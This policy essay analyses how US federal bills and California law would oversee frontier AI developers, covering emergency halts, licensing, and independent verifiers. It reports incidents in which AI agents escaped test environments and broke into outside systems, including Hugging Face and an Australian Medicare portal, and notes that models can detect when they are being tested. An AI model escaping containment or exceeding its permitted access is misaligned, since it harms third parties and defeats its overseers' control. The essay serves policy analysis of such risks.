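California is trying to enforce safety by suing OpenAI, without relying on an AI statute to define every duty. The attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but the state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards and that the attack was a foreseeable result.

To win on that theory, the state has to prove roughly three things. It must show what safeguards a careful developer would have used in July 2026 and that OpenAI's were worse. It must also show that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack of this general kind, and that better safeguards would probably have stopped the agents.

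Foreseeability may be the easiest part to prove. An OpenAI agent had breached the Australian Medicare portal a month earlier, and if OpenAI's staff knew about that by July, the company could hardly claim that an escape was unforeseeable. The standard of care is harder to prove, because no official standard for containing AI agents existed. Mascellino notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models reached outside systems. OpenAI could use those cases to argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. The state could answer that the whole industry was careless, an argument courts sometimes accept, but it would need experts to say what the industry should have done.

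California's attorneys general often sue companies under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful or unfair business practice and doesn't require the state to prove that anyone lost money. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, such as the one on computer access, which applies to people who knowingly enter a system without permission. OpenAI would reply that nobody at the company knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems. "Unfair" is a vaguer term, which makes it more useful to the state but also gives a judge more freedom to reject the claim.

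That law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on whether a court counts the attack as one violation or thousands. An injunction could matter far more, because a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests properly and let outsiders inspect the arrangements, which is close to what a safety regulator would do. The injunction would bind only OpenAI, although other developers might copy the arrangements to avoid being sued. Getting one could also take years. In 1994, Mississippi became the first state to sue the tobacco companies over health costs, and most states did not settle until 1998.

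The June executive order also directed federal prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But criminal law usually requires proof of human intent, so it is poorly suited to cases where an AI agent escapes from a test.

### What speed costs

The June letter came faster than any legislature could have acted, and it was easier to correct than a statute would have been. The department eased the controls after two weeks and dropped them four days later. The NSA can likewise raise or lower its threshold for covered models as capabilities change, without an amendment from Congress. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

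But nobody outside the government can check whether it was. When the administration issued the order, it didn't publish the text or its reasons. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office raised questions about what the action meant for other AI developers. The government can justify keeping the tests secret, since publishing a list of hacking tasks would help developers train for them and might help attackers. Secrecy about the procedure, such as how long a review takes or whether a developer can appeal, is harder to justify.

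The secrecy also affects some companies more than others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that large developers have read the August framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A smaller company that expects to train a covered model next year has to guess what the government will want. This advantage may be one reason large companies join voluntary schemes. Just Security argues that the best way to understand the June order is to ask how it gives more power to both industry and the White House.

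The government also treated the two leading developers differently. Anthropic, already fighting the Pentagon in court, received a binding order, while OpenAI received a request. The reason may be that Anthropic had already released Fable, while OpenAI showed officials its plans before launching. Or the administration may have been punishing a company it disliked. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and neither can the next developer deciding whether to disagree with the government in public. Unequal treatment could get much worse. In a hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress, an administration names its own party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaves out the other party's.

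### What survives a change of president

The Cyber Safety Review Board shows how easily a president can end what another president created. Biden ordered it in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022 without a statute of its own. Officials and private experts investigated major cyberattacks together, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, but in 2024 it still concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email accounts and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

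The department had asked Congress in 2023 to establish the board in law and give it subpoena power, but Congress didn't. Within a day or so of Trump's return to office in January 2025, the department dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the board's members. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and it never finished. Trump or a future president could end the Super Intelligence Force just as quickly, even in the middle of an investigation.

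One case doesn't establish a rule. The Biden administration announced the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute in 2023, also without a statute of its own. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept it testing models. Britain's AI Security Institute survived a change of governing party in 2024. Both institutes had technical staff whom the new governments found useful, whereas the review board had mostly part-time members and had repeatedly embarrassed people.

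A statute also doesn't guarantee that a body can keep working. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to oversee counterterrorism programmes, and in January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving it with too few to do most of its work. The board still exists in law, though, so a later president can appoint new members and it will have its old powers. Anyone who wanted to bring back the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no statute, would have to create it again.

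Biden's 2023 order on AI, including its reporting duty based on the Defense Production Act, lasted until Trump's first day back in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Voluntary promises have a similar weakness. Biden had also obtained safety pledges from AI companies, which included testing by outsiders. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) records that the companies intended to keep these pledges until regulations on the same subjects came into force, but Congress never passed any. Five of the six companies in Trump's accord had also signed Biden's pledges, and three years later they were again promising to let outsiders check their models.

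## Should advanced AI need permission before release, or only a power to stop it?

A statute could turn promises like these into duties that outlast a president, but Congress would still have to decide how much power the government should have over a particular model. The options range from letting developers release what they like and report their problems to keeping every frontier model off the market until an official approves it. The choice depends largely on how well anyone can recognise a dangerous model before its release.

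### From disclosure to licensing

The mildest option is disclosure, which is most of what California's SB 53 requires. A developer publishes its safety framework, reports some incidents and otherwise makes its own decisions about release. Officials don't have to predict anything, but disclosure works only if the developer notices a danger and describes it honestly, and somebody acts on that description in time.

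A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable precautions, and people harmed because it failed to do so can sue for damages. Officials don't have to predict the harm, because a court examines it afterwards, but the prospect of damages will change what a developer does only if it can foresee roughly what could go wrong.

An emergency order stops or restricts a model that a developer is already building, using or selling. It works if there are warning signs, officials notice them, and switching off the model still helps. Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until a public authority approves it. Licensing improves on an emergency order only if tests before release can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

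American transport law uses both approaches. Carmakers certify that their own new cars meet federal standards before selling them, and the government can order a recall later. A new aircraft design needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it carries passengers. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, despite a fatal flaw in its flight-control software. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA didn't ground the rest until three days after the second crash, more than four months after the first. Certification has presumably caught other flaws that the public never heard about. But both powers depended on officials understanding the software, and they didn't understand it well enough. Testing AI is even harder, because models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested.

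The options also differ in whether a model stays on while people argue about the evidence. Under licensing, the model stays off. Under an emergency order, the government shuts it off and the developer argues afterwards. If the government has to persuade a judge first, the model stays on until the judge decides. The evidence about a new model will usually be incomplete, so this default could matter more than the exact legal standard.

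### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is the most detailed of the 2026 texts. It combines disclosure with a power to issue emergency orders. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places more duties on larger developers. Every covered developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a report when it releases a new model. A developer must also publish and follow a safety framework if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed verifier to assess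 its safety practices continuously. Probably only about five companies are that large.

None of this requires a developer to get permission. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to build or run a frontier model, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no official has to approve it. The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a loose standard because a developer can claim very large benefits for almost any frontier model. Even if the verifier finds the risk too high, the developer can still release the model unless the Secretary of Commerce orders it not to.

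The secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. To meet the definition, the model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

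An order would work like this:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
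3. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on current facts.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules, which let officials suspend a supplier on the same grounds, use the phrase to mean roughly enough information for a reasonable belief. That is much less than proof that a catastrophe is probable. The standard for court review also favours the government, because judges could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

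Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would get little outside scrutiny. Courts could review it before a final order only on a constitutional claim, so an order that lapsed after 45 days might never face a judge. The secretary would have to send it to congressional committees within three days but wouldn't have to publish it. The government's controls on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days. A halt of that length could still happen under the Act without a published order or ordinary court review, although the company would get written reasons.

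The bill is meant to prevent a repeat of that episode. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), emergency orders would be the only way for any federal actor, expressly including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But this rule covers only restrictions made for that reason, so an administration that wanted to avoid the procedure could cite concerns about exports to foreigners instead.

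Developers that break the reporting rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and those that defy an emergency order up to $10 million, with each day counting as a new violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 60 days of defiance could cost as much as the largest fine the EU's AI Act allows for developers of general-purpose models. People who wilfully violate an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years. The bill creates no new liability for developers whose models harm somebody, but it leaves general state law in place, so victims could still sue for negligence.

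Trahan's November revision keeps the power to block dangerous models and still relies on independent verifiers, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills before Congress because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The revision also lost its Republican lead sponsor, Obernolte, that month. He has not formally joined it, though he and Trahan are still talking.

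### The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts

The SAFE AI Act draft, from Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, would have the government set safety standards that frontier models must meet. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before the developer used them internally or released them. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This is close to licensing, but it relies mainly on the standards and the power to block, whereas a licensing law would make every developer wait for approval.

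The draft includes a separate emergency power, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That phrase sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount, so an official could use the power before the danger reached the scale that the FRONTIER Act requires. A developer could also more easily argue that the danger wasn't serious.

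SAFE's liability rule, the most ambitious in these texts, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If victims only have to show that the model took the action and that the developer didn't intend it, they don't need to prove what a careful developer would have done, which California must prove in its suit against OpenAI. The rule would also give developers a reason to prevent harms far too small to count as catastrophic, but like any liability rule, it would deter the largest harms least.

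Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of these texts that clearly creates a licensing system, under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verifiers to evaluate models, while SAFE uses the government's own testers. The approval therefore depends on the quality of a private body's tests, unless officials are willing to overrule a favourable report.

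### Drafts from the Senate and from Anthropic

In September, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design those models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. These terms come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarised a Reuters report that relied on Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks.

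The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and they had published no text when the talks stalled later that month. A duty to prevent catastrophic risks would also do little for a company that lost a few million dollars if victims could sue only over a catastrophe.

Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder to block a model. *Politico* published the draft in October, after the company had been circulating it to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court. The department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer,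 its users and the public.

Critics said this could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety law, pointed out that the draft didn't also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. It gave the Commerce Department no power to define a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another statute if the first one proved too weak.

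Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. This partial concession leaves open whether Anthropic still wants the government to go to court before every halt.

There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. Anthropic had recently lost access to its own market because of a letter whose reasons the government never published, and a judge would at least have demanded them. Federal judges can also act within a day when a party shows that it can't wait. But the government will often have incomplete evidence about a new model, and Anthropic's draft resolves nearly every doubt in the developer's favour. Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on companies' security, models that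 escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. Those provisions would be more useful if officials could act quickly on what they learned.

The table compares the texts. A dash marks a point on which Hashim, his colleagues and Stan give no detail.

| Text | Who is covered | Who can stop a model, and on what showing | How long a halt lasts | Penalties | Liability for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
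| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Secretary of Commerce, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | $1 million per day for most duties; $10 million per day and prison for defying an order | No new rule; general state law applies |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Frontier developers | Government can block dangerous models | – | – | – |
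| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | Secretary of Commerce, if a release seems unacceptably dangerous or a model poses a serious and immediate danger | – | Civil penalties | Developer liable for unintended actions against third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | No release without approval | Until approval | – | – |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Government, if it judges a model unsafe; the company can go to court | – | – | Duty of care aimed at catastrophic risks |
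| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | A federal court, on a petition from the Commerce Department | – | – | – |

### One escape under five texts

Suppose one of the largest developers is testing a model that it hasn't released. The model escapes its test environment, breaks into another company's systems and does $5 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. California's law would probably not require a report, for the same reasons it didn't require one after the attack on Hugging Face.

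The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly require the developer to report such an incident. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a model, with no minimum amount of harm. The developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that this had happened. If it reported ten days late, it could owe $10 million, twice the damage the model did. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company might argue that it never lost control because its staff could have switched off the test at any time. That argument would be hard to reconcile with what the sponsors said. When they introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin cited a model that had just broken out of its developer's test environment as an incident that should not stay secret (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to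 Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

The bill is weaker on what happens after the report. Because this developer is in the largest tier, the department could demand an extra assessment of it, and the verifier could recommend better containment. The developer would then have to say how it planned to respond, but the bill contains no penalty for rejecting the advice. The attorney general could also sue to make the company follow its own safety framework, but that helps only if the framework promised adequate containment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, seems to have seen the problem. In August he was pushing for new language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

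Damage of $5 million is far below the bill's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, but the secretary could still order a halt. The order requires finding a risk of catastrophic damage, and the break-in would be evidence about what the model might do next. A halt might be justified if investigators found that the model had stopped only because the victim unplugged a server, and that it could have entered a hospital network or a power company by the same method. An order would be difficult to defend if the model had exploited an unusual mistake in one test setup. Trahan's November revision would probably treat the case similarly.

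Under SAFE, the victim would have an obvious claim for its $5 million. The government's evaluators might already be on site, and the regulator could require better containment through the safety standards. The secretary could also use the emergency power if the model still posed a serious and immediate danger.

MONITOR has the strictest rules on release, but this model hasn't been released, so the developer wouldn't need approval yet. The escape might become relevant only months later, when the developer applied for approval. Officials could then refuse until the company had fixed its containment. The Senate negotiators' power to block also concerned releases. Anthropic's draft does cover containment failures, but to halt the model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge, who would also consider what the developer stood to lose.

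| Text | Report | Order to correct the problem | Halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Yes, within 72 hours | Indirectly, through an assessment or a suit to enforce the developer's framework | Only if the escape shows a risk of catastrophe |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably, since it mandates incident reporting | Probably, through safety standards | Yes, if the danger is serious and immediate |
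| MONITOR Act | – | Probably, as a condition of later approval | Officials could refuse a release; power over the test itself is less clear |
| Senate negotiators' draft | – | – | Government could block a later release |
| Anthropic's draft | Possibly, under its containment provisions | – | Only by court order |

A strict rule about release can therefore do less in this case than a mild rule that covers internal use. Most public debate about licensing concerns product launches, but the worst known incidents of 2026 began in tests. Congress could also license internal use, but officials would have to decide when an experiment becomes a use, and a developer might need permission many times while developing one model.

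### When a licence is worth the delay

How much licensing adds to an emergency power depends on how accurate the tests are and how often officials could halt a dangerous model in time without licensing. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 of every 100 frontier models are dangerous enough to cause a disaster. A test before release catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Without licensing, officials halt half of the dangerous models in time.

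A government with only the emergency power prevents one of the two disasters on average. If it adds licensing, the test catches 1.6 of the two dangerous models and emergency halts stop half of the remaining 0.4, so the government prevents 1.8 disasters, a gain of 0.8. But licensing also needlessly delays 9.8 safe models. It is therefore worth adding if a disaster does more than about 12 times as much harm as a needless delay (9.8 divided by 0.8).

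More generally, the break-even ratio is (1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* × *s* × (1 − *h*)), where *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches, *f* the share of safe models it wrongly flags, and *h* the share of dangerous models that officials would halt in time. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, the ratio rises from 12 to about 20. If instead officials would halt nine out of ten dangerous models in time, the ratio rises to about 61, because few would be left for licensing to stop.

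If each needless delay cost $100 million, licensing would narrowly fail on the original numbers for a disaster that caused $1 billion in damage, the minimum the FRONTIER Act counts as a catastrophe. It would pass easily for a disaster that killed a thousand people. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, so such a disaster would be about 130 times as costly as the delay.

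The calculation leaves out the delay for safe models that pass the test, which counts against licensing. It also leaves out a possible benefit, that developers might build safer models if they knew officials would test them. Nobody has good estimates of the inputs, but people who argue about licensing often disagree about one of them without saying so. Someone who expects small incidents to reveal a dangerous model is assuming a high *h*, and will see licensing as mostly delay. Someone who worries about a model that helps a terrorist build a biological weapon is assuming a low *h*, because the attack may be the first sign of trouble.

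A waiting period is a possible compromise. Under a 1976 law, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and the government must go to court to block the merger. A similar rule for frontier models would give officials time to test each model without letting them delay its release indefinitely by doing nothing. The rule would work badly if 30 days were too short to test a model reliably, and Congress would need to fund enough testers to handle several launches at once.

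### Incumbents and open weights

Opponents of licensing say it protects the companies that already have licences. When Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models at a Senate hearing in May 2023, many people suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep out competitors. A large company can afford lawyers and safety staff and survive a six-month delay, but a start-up that has borrowed money to train one model may not be able to.

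Supporters of licensing can reply that the threshold matters more than the principle. A company that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations can usually afford to apply for a licence, and FRONTIER shows that Congress can reserve the heaviest duties for companies that spend billions. This answers the objection about fees better than the one about delay, and it doesn't help a firm that adapts somebody else's model. FRONTIER counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts an existing model), so a small company that fine-tuned a frontier model could arguably count as a frontier developer. A reporting law would be a nuisance to that company, but a licensing law could stop it altogether.

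Licensing should also be compared with the government's current practice, a secret testing framework that already gives large companies an advantage. A licensing law with published criteria, deadlines and appeals might favour incumbents less than this informal system does, but one with vague criteria would combine the disadvantages of licensing and the informal system.

Open-weight models are harder to license because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and run the model without telling anybody. A licensing official would therefore have to consider everything that strangers might turn the model into. An official who approves a dangerous model will get the blame, while few people will notice the benefits of a model that never came out, so the official's safest decision is usually to refuse. Licensing could end open-weight release at the frontier without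 Congress voting to ban it.

That would be a real loss, because researchers use open weights to study how models work, companies use them to keep confidential data on their own computers, and open weights make everyone less dependent on a few American firms. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them at that time. An American licensing law also wouldn't bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have published the weights of many of their models. If their open models were as capable as the ones American officials refused to license, the refusal would do little for safety.

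But an emergency order is nearly useless once a model's weights have been published. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and people who knowingly act together with them, so somebody who had downloaded the model independently could keep using it. In the calculation above, *h* falls to zero, and the break-even ratio falls from 12 to about 6. The case for requiring permission is therefore strongest for open-weight releases, which are also the releases that licensing would harm most.

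Congress could require approval only before a developer publishes the weights of a model above some level of capability, and rely on emergency orders for models that stay on the developer's servers. FRONTIER makes a milder distinction, treating publication of a model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment. The developer must publish the results but doesn't need anyone's approval. A law could also presume that weights are safe to publish once models with similar abilities have been on sale for a year without serious harm. Open models would then lag behind the frontier but wouldn't disappear. The lag would give defenders time to prepare, although a year of sales with safeguards switched on is only weak evidence of what people will do with a model once they can remove its safeguards.

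### Would a halt come in time?

The main objection to relying on emergency orders is that officials may have to wait until a catastrophe is about to happen. By then a model could have copied itself to other computers, or a user could have obtained instructions for building a weapon, and an order to the developer wouldn't stop the copies or the user.

FRONTIER's wording is somewhat better than this objection suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. Under a literal reading, the secretary has to show only that the risk exists now, not that the harm will happen soon. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean something more, and judges might agree. Congress could avoid years of litigation by deleting "imminent".

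A larger problem is that the secretary might not learn about the danger. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours, but only the largest developers have to hire a verifier. Smaller frontier developers send incident reports to an official in the same department, who has no duty to pass them on to the secretary. The bill also gives the department no subpoena power to investigate what a report leaves out. Even a secretary who learns of the danger doesn't have to act, so an administration that considers AI risk a hoax could leave the power unused.

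Representatives Lieu and Moran chose a different trigger in their July bill. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* says the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". Officials can show capability much earlier than they can show an imminent risk, since a test result may be enough. But every frontier model may soon be capable of catastrophic harm in the wrong hands. Officials could then shut down any frontier model at their discretion, which would be close to licensing but without the deadlines and criteria that a licensing law could include.

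Congress could instead match the size of the intervention to the strength of the evidence. FRONTIER already lets the secretary restrict a single use, a group of users or a means of access, or allow a model to keep running with particular safeguards. But the secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk before taking even the smallest of these steps. A bill could keep that test for a complete halt and let officials order better containment after any serious escape. The developer in the $5 million case would then have to fix its test environment before continuing, without anyone having to prove that the next escape would do $1 billion of damage.

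Judges could also be involved earlier. In urgent cases, a federal judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the court extends it. Congress could give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power to stop a model for 14 days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The Secretary could then stop a model as quickly as under FRONTIER, and a company in Anthropic's position would get a hearing in two weeks, whereas under FRONTIER it could wait 45 days or more to see a judge.

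## Who should check the developers?

An official deciding whether to halt a model will rely mostly on information from inside the company that developed it. The developer can collect and judge that information itself and send reports to the government, or it can hire a government-licensed private verifier to do this. Government staff can also test the models themselves.

A developer's own staff know its models best but have the most to lose from reporting a problem. Government evaluators don't need the company's money, but they work for a president who may want to spare one company or punish another. Private verifiers face less pressure from the president, but they depend on the companies that hire them for income.

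### Developers that report on themselves

Self-reporting costs the government very little, which is one reason California could start with it in SB 53. It works reasonably well for facts that a company can't easily hide, such as the release of a new model, but less well for judgments, such as whether an agent's odd behaviour was a serious incident or just a bug. The people making that judgment may have worked on the model for a year and have a launch in two weeks, so they can get it wrong without being dishonest.

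The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets selected Boeing employees approve much of the work on its behalf. Boeing surveyed those employees in 2016, during the certification of the 737 MAX, and 39% of those who replied had perceived potential undue pressure. House investigators later concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software from the FAA. After two 737 MAX crashes, Congress gave the FAA more say over who these employees are but kept the system, because the FAA still couldn't do the work alone. An AI regulator with too few engineers would probably rely on the companies in the same way, even if the law required independent testing.

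### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a way to use private expertise without letting companies judge themselves. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would write their own detailed requirements, invent their own tests, and compete on price and quality. The government would check their results and take away the licences of those that failed.

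With private regulators, legislators wouldn't need to know how to test a frontier model. The regulators could also pay market salaries and change a test within a week, without a year of rulemaking. The obvious objection is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark answer that a lenient regulator would lose its licence when its clients missed the government's targets.

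That answer depends on the government being able to measure the outcomes, and for catastrophes it mostly can't. Suppose each of five frontier developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year under a strict regulator and a 2% chance under a lenient one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 61% if all five had strict regulators and 36% if all had lenient ones. A government that saw no catastrophe in a decade would therefore learn little about which kind of regulator it had licensed. It would have to judge the regulators on more frequent events, such as smaller incidents, or retest some of the models itself and count the problems the regulators had missed.

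### The verifiers in FRONTIER and MONITOR

The FRONTIER Act is fairly close to a regulatory market. Under the July text from the U.S. House, a firm that wants a verifier's licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date. The department may license the firm only if the plan is adequate and the firm has shown that it is independent of the AI industry.

A verifier must lose its licence if the models it verified turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This rule gives the verifier a reason to report problems in writing.

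The developer must give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer can impose security rules, but the verifier must disclose any serious limit on what it could see. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't formally hold the report back. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough. If new information makes an earlier report wrong, the verifier must say so within seven days. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours.

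Anthropic's draft bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to report it. Under FRONTIER, the reporting period starts when the verifier concludes that the danger exists.

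FRONTIER gives verifiers that make mistakes much more protection. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes sense, since few firms would risk a billion-dollar liability for an assessment fee. But this much protection leaves the loss of a licence as almost the only penalty for careless work. Congress could cap the damages instead.

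The first assessments might begin only about 18 months after the president signed the bill, or later if no good firms applied. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier gets its licence.

The verifiers' independence would matter even more under the MONITOR Act, because officials would use their findings to decide whether a model could go on sale.

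### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Under FRONTIER, the developer hires its verifier, and the department sets the verifiers' conflict-of-interest rules. A separate annual audit checks only whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. The bill bars developers from making payment for this audit depend on the result. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule for evaluators.

Even with a ban on paying for good results, verifiers would have a reason to please developers, because a developer can hire a different verifier the next year. Only about five companies would have to use a verifier under the FRONTIER bill. If three verifiers shared five equally valuable clients, losing one client would cost the average verifier 60% of its revenue from this work. The department could reduce this pressure by making it difficult to dismiss a verifier, but the bill doesn't require that.

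Credit rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could take their business elsewhere if they didn't like a rating. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The conflict wasn't the only cause, because the agencies also used poor models and assumed that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country. But the conflict gave them little reason to look for errors that were making them money.

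An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence, because it tested a remedy. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied several hundred industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of the readings taken again. Auditors in that group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors hired by AI developers would have a similar incentive to report favorably, although catastrophic risk is much harder to measure than smoke, and a regulator would have trouble repeating an assessment that relied on judgment.

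Congress could adopt the same remedy by collecting a fee from developers and having the department assign the verifiers. This change would probably face resistance. In 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign rating agencies to some securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only required a study of the idea, and regulators never adopted it. The White House's voluntary scheme has the same conflict of interest, because the six companies are due to hire their own auditors by 31 December.

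State legislators are also interested in outside checks, though they are "still learning about the job" (News From The States, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). In July, state senators in Massachusetts approved a provision under which outside evaluators would have to check the most capable models for catastrophic risk, which would go further than the audits in Illinois. But the House left frontier AI out of its version, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). California legislators now want to station independent auditors inside the companies (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026).

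### Government evaluators inside the company

The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft would avoid the verifier's conflict of interest. They would work inside the companies, much like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who have offices at American nuclear power plants and can walk around them without an appointment. An evaluator on site could notice problems that no document would mention, such as a team that had stopped reading its monitoring alerts.

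People who spend every day at a company can start to see things its way. In 2009, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its staff had been too deferential to the large banks they supervised. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits an inspector's time at one plant to seven years for this reason. AI evaluators would need much shorter postings, perhaps a year or two. They would also need a ban on taking a job at the company soon afterwards, though this would be unpopular with the people the government most needs to recruit.

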